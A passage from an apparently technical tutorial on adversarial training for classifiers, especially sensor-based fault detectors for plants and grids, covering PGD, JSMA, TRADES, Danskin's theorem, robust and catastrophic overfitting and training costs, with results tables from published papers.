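4. Project δ back onto the perturbation set by replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means cutting any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε. Then trim δ so that x + δ stays within the valid range of the data.
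5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of K steps.

A defender can also restart the whole search from several random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

Using the sign keeps the search moving when the gradient is tiny. If the linear classifier above had a score of 8 instead of 0.8, the gradient would be 0.0003 × w in size, and a search that moved in proportion to it would barely leave its starting point. A signed step still moves each input by α. Under an ℓ2 limit, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) gets the same effect by dividing the gradient by its length before each step. If the step makes δ longer than ε, the method shrinks it back to length ε.

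An input that starts at −ε may need to reach +ε, so the number of steps K times the step size α should be at least 2ε. Goodwin and colleagues set α = 2.5ε/K, which allows a total movement of 2.5ε. Very large steps are no better, because if α is 2ε or more, every signed step moves each input straight to one of its limits and the search never covers the interior of the set.

Well-known settings do not always meet this rule. For digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A pixel can then move at most 0.4 in total, but crossing the set can take 0.6. A pixel that starts at a random point has a one-in-three chance of being too far from a given limit to reach it. For CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of 2 and ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel can move at most 14, but crossing the set can take 16.

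Longer searches and more restarts did find more errors in their adversarially trained digit network:

| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3 |

Training used a single start, because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up. A final test has no later pass to make up for an unlucky start, so restarts matter more there.

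### Projection when readings must balance

For plant data, the defender imposes limits on the attacker in the projection step. Separate budgets only require limiting each channel separately, and δᵢ stays at 0 for channels the attacker cannot reach. Balance equations are slightly harder to enforce.

In the earlier example of a junction with three meters, a perturbation must satisfy δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃. Suppose the limit on each change is 0.1 and a signed step produces δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which breaks the balance by 0.1. The nearest balanced perturbation spreads the correction equally over the three meters, giving (0.133, 0.067, 0.067), but the first change is now over its limit. Cutting only that change to 0.1 would break the balance again. Multiplying all three changes by 0.75 gives (0.1, 0.05, 0.05), which meets both conditions.

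Scaling works here because a balanced perturbation stays balanced when every part of it shrinks by the same factor. If zero change is allowed and the constraints are linear balances and limits of this kind, scaling always returns an allowed perturbation. With many equations and limits, that perturbation may not be the nearest allowed one, and a defender may need a standard optimisation routine to find the nearest.

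### Can PGD stand in for every gradient attack?

PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Goodwin and colleagues write that it converges to the best solution as the number of steps grows, but a deep network's loss can have many peaks, and the search may stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee in advance, and they support PGD with experiments.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" took five images each from the digit and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image until the loss levelled off. The searches ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed perturbations. Yet for each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower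 for the adversarially trained ones.

They concluded that higher peaks in the loss, if any exist, are hard to find with gradients. They conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist every first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher is considered secure if breaking it would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, they argued, a model that resisted first-order attacks would resist all the attacks then in use.

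Other tests gave the conjecture some support. Thirty steps of an attack with a different loss function reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.8%, about the same as 20 steps of PGD (45.8%). Mądry and colleagues also invited outsiders to attack their models. The best of about fifteen early entries lowered the digit network's accuracy to roughly 93% without access to its parameters, and nobody beat the team's own transferred attack on the CIFAR-10 network.

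The evidence has several gaps. Running PGD 100,000 times shows that PGD gives consistent results, but a different method could find a higher peak that PGD rarely reaches. Five images per dataset is also a small sample. The conjecture concerns searches that run until the loss levels off, whereas the searches used in training usually stop after a few steps.

A network can also resist gradient-based attacks better than it resists other attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust digit network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which passed on a pixel's brightness only above some threshold. Below the threshold, the filter's output is constant, so the gradient through it is zero and doesn't show which way to change the pixel, although a large enough change would still affect the output. An attack that tries changes without using gradients could do better, so the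 final test needs to include other kinds of attack as well.

The loss function itself can also mislead the search. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the use of a stand-in for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, in the usual form of adversarial training. A higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose a fault classifier has three labels and the search can reach two perturbations:

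| Perturbation | Correct label's score | Other scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33, 0.33 | 1.08 | right |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | wrong |

A search that maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbed input that the model still classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Detectors with only two labels don't have this problem, because their cross-entropy rises exactly when the wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's. It matters more for grid models that sort events into many types. To avoid it, Robey and colleagues run a separate search for each wrong label, maximising that label's score minus the correct label's, and train on the input with the largest difference.

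PGD is still a common choice despite these gaps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used it to attack LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two large models that answer questions about images. PGD is a reasonable default for training a plant or grid model if the defender checks that more steps and restarts no longer raise the loss much.

### Why training on the worst input lowers the worst-case loss

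After the search, training adjusts the parameters θ as though the perturbed input were an ordinary training example. This needs some justification, because changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst, and the usual gradient computation ignores that effect.

The justification comes from a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one input, the maximum over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y). If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches that maximum, then

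gradient of φ at θ = gradient of L(f_θ(x + δ*), y) with respect to θ, holding δ* fixed.

Because δ* already maximises the loss, any shift in δ* caused by a very small change in θ has a negligible effect on the loss. Training can therefore treat δ* as fixed when updating θ.

The linear example confirms this. As long as no weight is zero, the worst-case score is w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Differentiating the resulting loss with respect to w gives −0.562 × (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), and so does computing the ordinary gradient at the perturbed input (0.1, 0.5, 0.1). A descent step with this gradient mainly raises the second weight from −1 toward zero, which reduces the damage an attacker can do through the second input. The gradient at the clean input is −0.310 × (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so a descent step with it would mainly raise the first and third weights.

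The theorem assumes that:

- the perturbation set is compact, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its edges;
- the loss is continuous and has a gradient with respect to θ that changes continuously with both θ and δ;
- the search has found a true maximum.

The formula above also requires that only one perturbation maximises the loss. When several tie, the theorem gives only the slope of φ in each direction h, which is the largest value of h · (gradient at δ) among the tied perturbations.

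When perturbations tie for the highest loss, the usual training step can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and perturbations A and B tie. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. If the search finds only A, the training step moves the parameters in the direction (−1, −2). The loss at A then falls at a rate of 5, but the loss at B rises at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

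Mądry and colleagues had claimed that the gradient at any one maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample that works for every learning rate, the setting that scales each parameter update. Cevher, a co-author, gives a simple version in a seminar talk. If the loss is θδ and δ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss, so each one is a maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so training lowers θ below zero, and the worst-case loss rises from its minimum. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a sharp corner, such as |θ| at zero, it rises in both directions.

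Near-ties for the worst perturbation seem to be common. Cevher reports that perturbations found from different starting points stay well apart but have similar losses, which agrees with what Mądry and colleagues saw in their 100,000 restarts. This finding supports PGD as a search method but weakens the case for using Danskin's theorem, which works most cleanly with a single worst perturbation. If the losses are only nearly equal, the theorem still holds for a small enough step, but a normal training step may be too large.

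Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy that uses several perturbations of each input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction for updating the parameters depends on all the worst perturbations, and that the method approximates it from a limited number of them. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two standard components, and the paper says current theory cannot explain why.

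Random restarts between passes may be part of the reason. In the example with two tied perturbations, a search that finds A on one pass and B on the next gives steps of (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). Their average is (−1, 0), which lowers both losses.

The other assumptions also hold only partly in practice. ReLU units have no gradient at zero, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly there. More seriously, PGD finds only approximate or local maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as Maini and colleagues note. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the true maximum within some smaller part of Δ. Training on it therefore lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that part, but the loss may still rise elsewhere in Δ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor enough search can give a misleading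 gradient, and notes that people commonly stop the search early anyway.

The theory is firmer for linear models, whose usual losses are convex in the parameters, meaning that the loss surface is bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses the fact that this makes the worst-case loss convex too. The gradient at any perturbation that truly maximises the loss is then a subgradient of the worst-case loss, which is the slope of a plane that touches the surface and never rises above it. Standard methods can use subgradients to reach the minimum, even if some steps raise the loss.

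This depends on small updates. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that if the model and attacker take turns making the best possible response to each other's last move, the process may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists. This is a reason to change the parameters only a little after each search, instead of training fully on one batch of perturbed inputs before generating the next.

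### Changing only a few readings

FGSM and PGD under an ℓ∞ limit usually change every input slightly. An attacker who controls only a few sensors can change those readings a lot but cannot change the others. Studies of sensor data often model this attacker with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced for images in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*.

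JSMA aims for a particular wrong label t. It uses the slopes of the model's output scores instead of the slope of the loss. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes, with one entry for each pair of input and output. In its basic form, the method repeats three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Give each input a saliency value for an increase in that input. The value is zero if the increase would lower the score for t or raise the combined score of the other labels. Otherwise, it is the slope of the score for t multiplied by the size of the slope of the others' combined score.
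3. Change the input with the highest value by a fixed amount.

The search stops when the model predicts t or the number of changed inputs reaches the limit. The same formula with the signs reversed picks inputs to decrease.

In practice, few single inputs pass the test in step 2, so Papernot and colleagues choose two at a time. In their example, increasing one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the other labels' combined score at a rate of 0.1. For a second pixel, the rates are −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel passes alone, but the pair does because its combined rates are 4.5 and −5.9. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs to check, while a SWaT state with 51 values has only 1,275.

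On handwritten digits, JSMA produced the chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Each example took less than a second. The change to each pixel was large, however, and in one set of tests JSMA raised each chosen pixel straight to full brightness.

On sensor data, such large jumps need the same limits on reach, range, balance and labels as any other perturbation. The original method does not enforce balance equations.

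JSMA also solves a different problem from the inner maximisation. It searches for a few changes that produce a wrong label and stops as soon as it finds them, so its examples tend to lie just past the boundary between two labels. Larger changes to the same sensors could raise the loss further. To train against the worst case for a known group of sensors, a defender can run PGD with a wide budget for each of those sensors and zero for the rest. JSMA is more useful when the defender doesn't know which few sensors an attacker would choose.

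## Training on the perturbed inputs

Adversarial training alternates between searching for perturbations and updating the model. Goodwin and colleagues write the procedure as a loop. In general form, it has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of N training pairs (x, y).
2. For each input, search for the perturbation δ* in Δ that raises the current model's loss most. The weights stay fixed during the search.
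3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed inputs x + δ*, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the parameters θ, and update θ ← θ − η · gradient, where η is the learning rate.
5. Return to step 1, so that the next search attacks the updated model.

One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Goodwin and colleagues train for 150 epochs, so they use their search to attack each input 150 times, each time with different model weights.

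### A worked update

In the earlier linear example, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the attack moved the input from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.1). At the perturbed input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights was −0.562 × (0.1, 0.5, 0.1). With a learning rate of 1, the update subtracts this gradient from the weights, giving about (2.056, −0.719, 0.556).

A new search finds the same perturbed input, but its score has risen from −0.25 to about −0.10. A second update makes the prediction correct:

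| Updates | Weights | Worst perturbed input | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.25 |
| 1 | (2.056, −0.719, 0.556) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.10 |
| 2 | (2.109, −0.457, 0.609) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (2.158, −0.212, 0.658) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.18 |
| 4 | (2.203, 0.016, 0.703) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.29 |

The second weight changes fastest because the second input is the largest after the attack. This weight crosses zero at the fourth update. An attacker then does more harm by lowering the second input than by raising it, so the next search for the worst perturbation will lower it.

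### Why one-off augmentation leaves new weak points

Several studies of grids and water plants use a procedure that needs less computation because it generates the adversarial examples only once. The defender trains a model in the ordinary way, attacks it, adds the resulting examples to the training data and trains again. These examples exploit the old model's weaknesses, but retraining changes the weights, so the worst perturbations for the new model may not be among them.

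The linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose training had kept reusing the stored input (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) without searching again. The second weight would have kept growing, and after about 75 updates the weights would be roughly (3.2, 4.8, 1.7). The stored input would then score 2.9, but the score of the new worst input, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), would be falling below zero. Training on the clean input as well would prevent this error, but the worst-case score would settle near 0.23 while the stored input's score kept rising.

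Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared the two procedures on text classifiers, using an attack that replaces words with synonyms. To regenerate the perturbed inputs during training, they attacked the current model at every step and filled half of each batch with the resulting texts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Allowed rewordings per text | Ordinary training | One-off | Regenerated |
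|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences | about 28 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | about 10²⁵ | 50.0 | 62.3 | 68.7 |
| Full film reviews | about 10⁶⁴ | 41.2 | 54.3 | 78.9 |

When an attacker had only 28 rewordings to choose from, one-off augmentation did almost as well as regeneration. The gap was much wider for longer texts, which give an attacker far more alternatives. Sensor readings that can take any value within a budget are more like the longer texts. On the full reviews, adding 12 random rewordings of each text gave 60.1%, better than adding one example from a one-off search. A defender who can't regenerate examples should therefore at least compare one-off augmentation with random changes.

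One-off augmentation can even do harm. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack could alter six numeric inputs, such as age and working hours. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes and is 50% for random guessing.

| Model | Training | Clean | Under attack, ε = 0.3 |
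|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5 | 64.1 |
| | One-off | 69.6 | 29.6 |
| | Regenerated | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 78.3 | 62.8 |
| | One-off | 78.6 | 4.5 |
| | Regenerated | 77.5 | 74.2 |

The neural network with one-off augmentation had the best clean accuracy but failed almost completely under attack. Rivas and Frank kept only the average results for the one-off models, so the spread between runs is unknown. The gaps are very large, however.

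### Fully perturbed or mixed batches

Mądry and colleagues replace every input in the batch with its perturbed version. This follows from the training objective. The perturbation set normally includes δ = 0, so the loss on a clean input cannot exceed the worst-case loss, and lowering the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss.

The clean loss may still end up higher than it needs to be, and for a plant detector that can mean more false alarms. Mixed batches give clean inputs some weight of their own. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

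α · L(f_θ(x), y) + (1 − α) · L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

with α = 0.5. They regenerated δ continually, and say that they did not explore other values of α because their first guess worked well enough.

The share of perturbed inputs can matter a lot, as Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, found when they varied it together with the training budget ε. Their search over 50 settings for a network that reads house numbers from street photographs gave these results, all tested at ε = 0.03:

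| Setting | Share perturbed | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | none | 99.3 | 0.4 |
| Most robust | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9 | 40.0 |
| Most robust with clean accuracy at most 14 points lower | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

The setting with fewer perturbed inputs and a smaller budget had 1.7 points less robust accuracy but almost 15 points more clean accuracy. For handwritten digits, the most robust setting perturbed 86% of inputs, so the best share has to be found separately for each model and dataset. Duesterwald and colleagues set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy in advance, then choose the most robust setting within it. A plant operator could set the limit as a number of false alarms per week.

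### TRADES

Training on a mixed batch compares both the clean and the perturbed predictions with the label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a method that compares the perturbed prediction with the clean prediction instead of with the label.

The idea comes from splitting the robust error rate into two parts. The first is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The second is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between labels for an allowed perturbation to change the prediction. TRADES has one term for each part:

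L(f_θ(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in Δ of D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ)).

D measures how far apart the two sets of output scores are. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). For scores p and q, this is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the labels, and it is zero when the scores are identical.

Before any update in the linear example, the score for the correct label is 0.690 on the clean input and 0.438 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is 0.371, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.129. With 1/λ = 6, a common value in the TRADES experiments, the TRADES objective is 0.371 + 6 × 0.129 ≈ 1.15. The standard objective is 0.826, the loss on the perturbed input alone.

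At δ = 0 the two predictions are the same, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A gradient search that started there would have no direction to follow, so Zhang and colleagues start it from x plus a tiny amount of random noise.

The weight 1/λ lets the defender choose between clean and robust accuracy. In their tests of one CIFAR-10 network, it had this effect:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
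|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only one point and reduced clean accuracy by two, so there is little reason to raise it much higher.

With the same network and training settings, TRADES is somewhat more robust than the standard objective. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 53.8% accuracy for TRADES and 51.9% for the standard objective under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Clean accuracy was 85.5% for TRADES and 87.4% for the standard objective, so TRADES lost about as much clean accuracy as it gained in robustness.

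The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so a defender can compute it on the unlabelled logs that a plant produces all the time. This may be a bigger advantage for plants and grids than for image classifiers. But the term still penalises any change in the prediction, so a perturbation that turns a normal record into a real fault harms training as much as it does in standard adversarial training.

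### Starting gradually

Early in training, a model predicts poorly even on clean inputs, and a full-strength attack may make it harder for the model to learn anything. Some defenders therefore start with a model already trained on clean data, or raise ε from zero over the first epochs.

Pang and colleagues found that raising ε gradually over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs made almost no difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.2% to 48.5%, compared with 48.5% when training used the full ε from the start. Their network trained normally either way, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for models that fail to train when ε starts at its full value.

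They also tested a method that weakens the attack by stopping each search early, with a limit that loosens as training goes on. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 86.5%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell by no more than a point. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two points or more, so a defender who tested only with PGD could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement.

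### Model size and extra data

Adversarial training needs a larger model than ordinary training does. The classifier has to put the whole perturbation set around each training input on the correct side of the boundary, not just the input itself, and that usually takes a more complicated boundary.

Mądry and colleagues found that small digit-recognition networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. For adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues widened each layer of their network from 240 units to 1,600. Enlarging a network helps less once it is large. In Pang and colleagues' tests, moving from a standard 18-layer network to a much larger one raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, and doubling the width of the larger network added one more percentage point.

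Many plant detectors are small, so they are at risk of collapse. A defender can check for collapse by counting how often the model predicts each label. If a detector labels everything normal, its accuracy may still look high because attacks are rare in the data.

More training data also helps. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple theoretical settings. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. This raised the best robust accuracy during training from 53.3% to 59.8%.

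Defenders can also generate new training records from existing ones. Mixup, for example, takes a weighted average of two inputs and of their labels. If two sensor records satisfy a linear balance equation, their average does too. But averaging would also turn an open valve and a shut valve into a partly open one, and it can produce records that violate nonlinear physical laws. Generating records with a plant simulator avoids these problems, although the model may learn the simulator's errors.

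### Robust overfitting

Training for longer often hurts adversarially trained models, though it rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning. Rice and colleagues found that after a certain point, the loss on perturbed training inputs keeps falling while robust accuracy on new inputs gets worse, which they call robust overfitting.

They replicated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training over 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end. The same thing happened on other image datasets:

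| Data | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

To detect overfitting, a defender sets aside some validation data, attacks it after every epoch and plots the model's robust accuracy. If the curve peaks and then falls while the training loss continues to drop, the model is overfitting. Clean validation accuracy may not reveal the overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their clean validation error was nearly flat while the error on adversarial validation examples was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

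Early stopping, which keeps the model from the epoch with the best robust validation accuracy, avoids nearly all the loss from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and used them to choose a model with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best model at any point in the run had 53.3%. The best model can appear very early. In one of Goodwin and colleagues' runs on a subset of ImageNet, it appeared 2.6 hours into nearly 39 hours of training.

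The usual remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping when used on their own. After full training, penalising large weights gave at most 47.0% robust accuracy, blanking out random patches of the images gave 51.2% and mixup gave 50.9%. Larger networks were more robust overall but still overfitted. Adding unlabelled images was the only measure that clearly improved on early stopping, and it still needed early stopping to avoid large swings between epochs.

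Early stopping can also distort comparisons between methods. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES and 47.0% for a standard adversarially trained model, but their TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues stopped standard adversarial training at its best epoch, it reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack. Most of TRADES's apparent advantage therefore came from stopping at the right time.

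For plant data, the validation records should come from different days than the training records. Successive log entries are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data into the validation set and could hide the overfitting.

Recent work has reduced robust overfitting but has not settled its cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is severe at larger budgets and much milder at ε = 2/255, and proposes an explanation based on features shared by several classes. If the same pattern holds for sensor data, detectors trained with tight budgets should show less robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective instead, and criticises earlier remedies as heuristics. In its experiments, robust overfitting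 disappeared when the search for perturbations maximised a wrong label's lead over the correct label, as Robey and colleagues had proposed, instead of the cross-entropy.

Other methods narrow the gap between the best and final models. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a single-step method whose accuracy under PGD was 60.4% at its best and 59.7% at the end of training. Another option is weight averaging, in which the final model's weights are an average of the weights from many points in training. Multi-step training with weight averaging was the most robust method in a comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), but each model was still chosen by its accuracy under PGD after every epoch. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial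 training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate it. A defender should therefore keep a validation curve whichever method they use.

### What to record

Small differences in training settings can change robust accuracy as much as a new method does. Pang and colleagues compared the published settings of about twenty methods and found them highly inconsistent. One example is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased one network's accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 56.6%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Someone who repeated the training with the wrong weight decay might never notice the mistake, because clean accuracy would look normal.

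Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, give a typical current recipe:

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Data and model | CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual network |
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
| Training attack | PGD, 10 steps of ε/4 |
| Length | 100 epochs, batches of 128 |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
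| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 75 and 90 |
| Result of standard adversarial training | 85.0% clean, 49.1% under 20-step PGD, 44.3% under AutoAttack |

The result belongs in the record because it lets another person check whether their own run has worked. A full record also needs:

- how the search starts, how many restarts it uses and how it keeps readings within range;
- the share of each batch that is perturbed, and the value of 1/λ for TRADES;
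- the rule for choosing the final model, with both the best and the last validation results;
- the random seeds and the exact division of the data;
- for plant data, the scaling of each channel, its budget and the balance equations that the search enforces;
- whether batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, uses the current batch's statistics or stored averages during the attack.

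Papers on adversarial training need to state the search's step size, step count and starting point as well as the budget ε. Rivas and Frank set a training budget of 0.3, but their search took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so it could not move an input by more than 0.10. They report this limit and all three details, without which a reader would have assumed that the models had trained against perturbations three times as large.

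## What adversarial training costs in computation, accuracy and data

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and needs more data. Most measurements of these drawbacks come from image classifiers, and some look quite different for a small model that processes sensor readings.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. A K-step PGD search adds K more of each, so a training step takes about K + 1 times as much computation, or about eleven times as much when K = 10.

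Goodwin and colleagues timed the difference on two graphics processors, and the results roughly match this count:

| Training | CIFAR-10 (hours) | Subset of ImageNet (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 17.7 |
| 1-step search | 2.9 | 39.8 |
| 7-step search | 9.1 | 127.5 |

Eight processors cut the 7-step CIFAR-10 run to 3.0 hours. More hardware shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation, and the K steps must still run one after another because each starts where the last one ended.

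### Reusing gradients

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that a single backward pass can produce the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to the input. PGD training computes them in separate passes. Their "free" method uses one pass for both:

1. Run the perturbed batch forward and backward once, and keep both gradients.
2. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other.
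3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and start from the last perturbation.

The method divides the number of passes through the data by m so that the total work stays the same as in ordinary training. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
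| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the method matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Larger values of m reduced clean accuracy, partly because the model trains on the same few inputs many times in a row.

### One step from a random start

FGSM training needs only two passes per batch, but in earlier tests it left models defenceless against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made it effective against PGD by starting the search at a random point in the perturbation set. They then took one signed gradient step of 1.25ε and clipped the result to the perturbation budget.

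They tested each model against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. All the CIFAR-10 runs below used the same network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rose and then fell.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of ε | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
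| Random start, step of 2ε | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe their method as being as effective as PGD training, but in this table PGD training is 4.6 points more robust. Their method reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code. But PGD training took only 17.5 minutes to reach 45% when it used the same network, arithmetic and learning-rate schedule as their method. The single step therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and a defender can get the rest of the speed-up while still using PGD.

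### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to PGD. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one collapse at around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

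FGSM finds the worst perturbation reliably only if the gradient points in nearly the same direction everywhere in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this alignment as the cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After that, FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, so the model was in effect training on clean data.

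*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracked a collapse more closely, saving the model every 100 batches. Between two saved copies, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving the weights gradually from a robust version to the collapsed one changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

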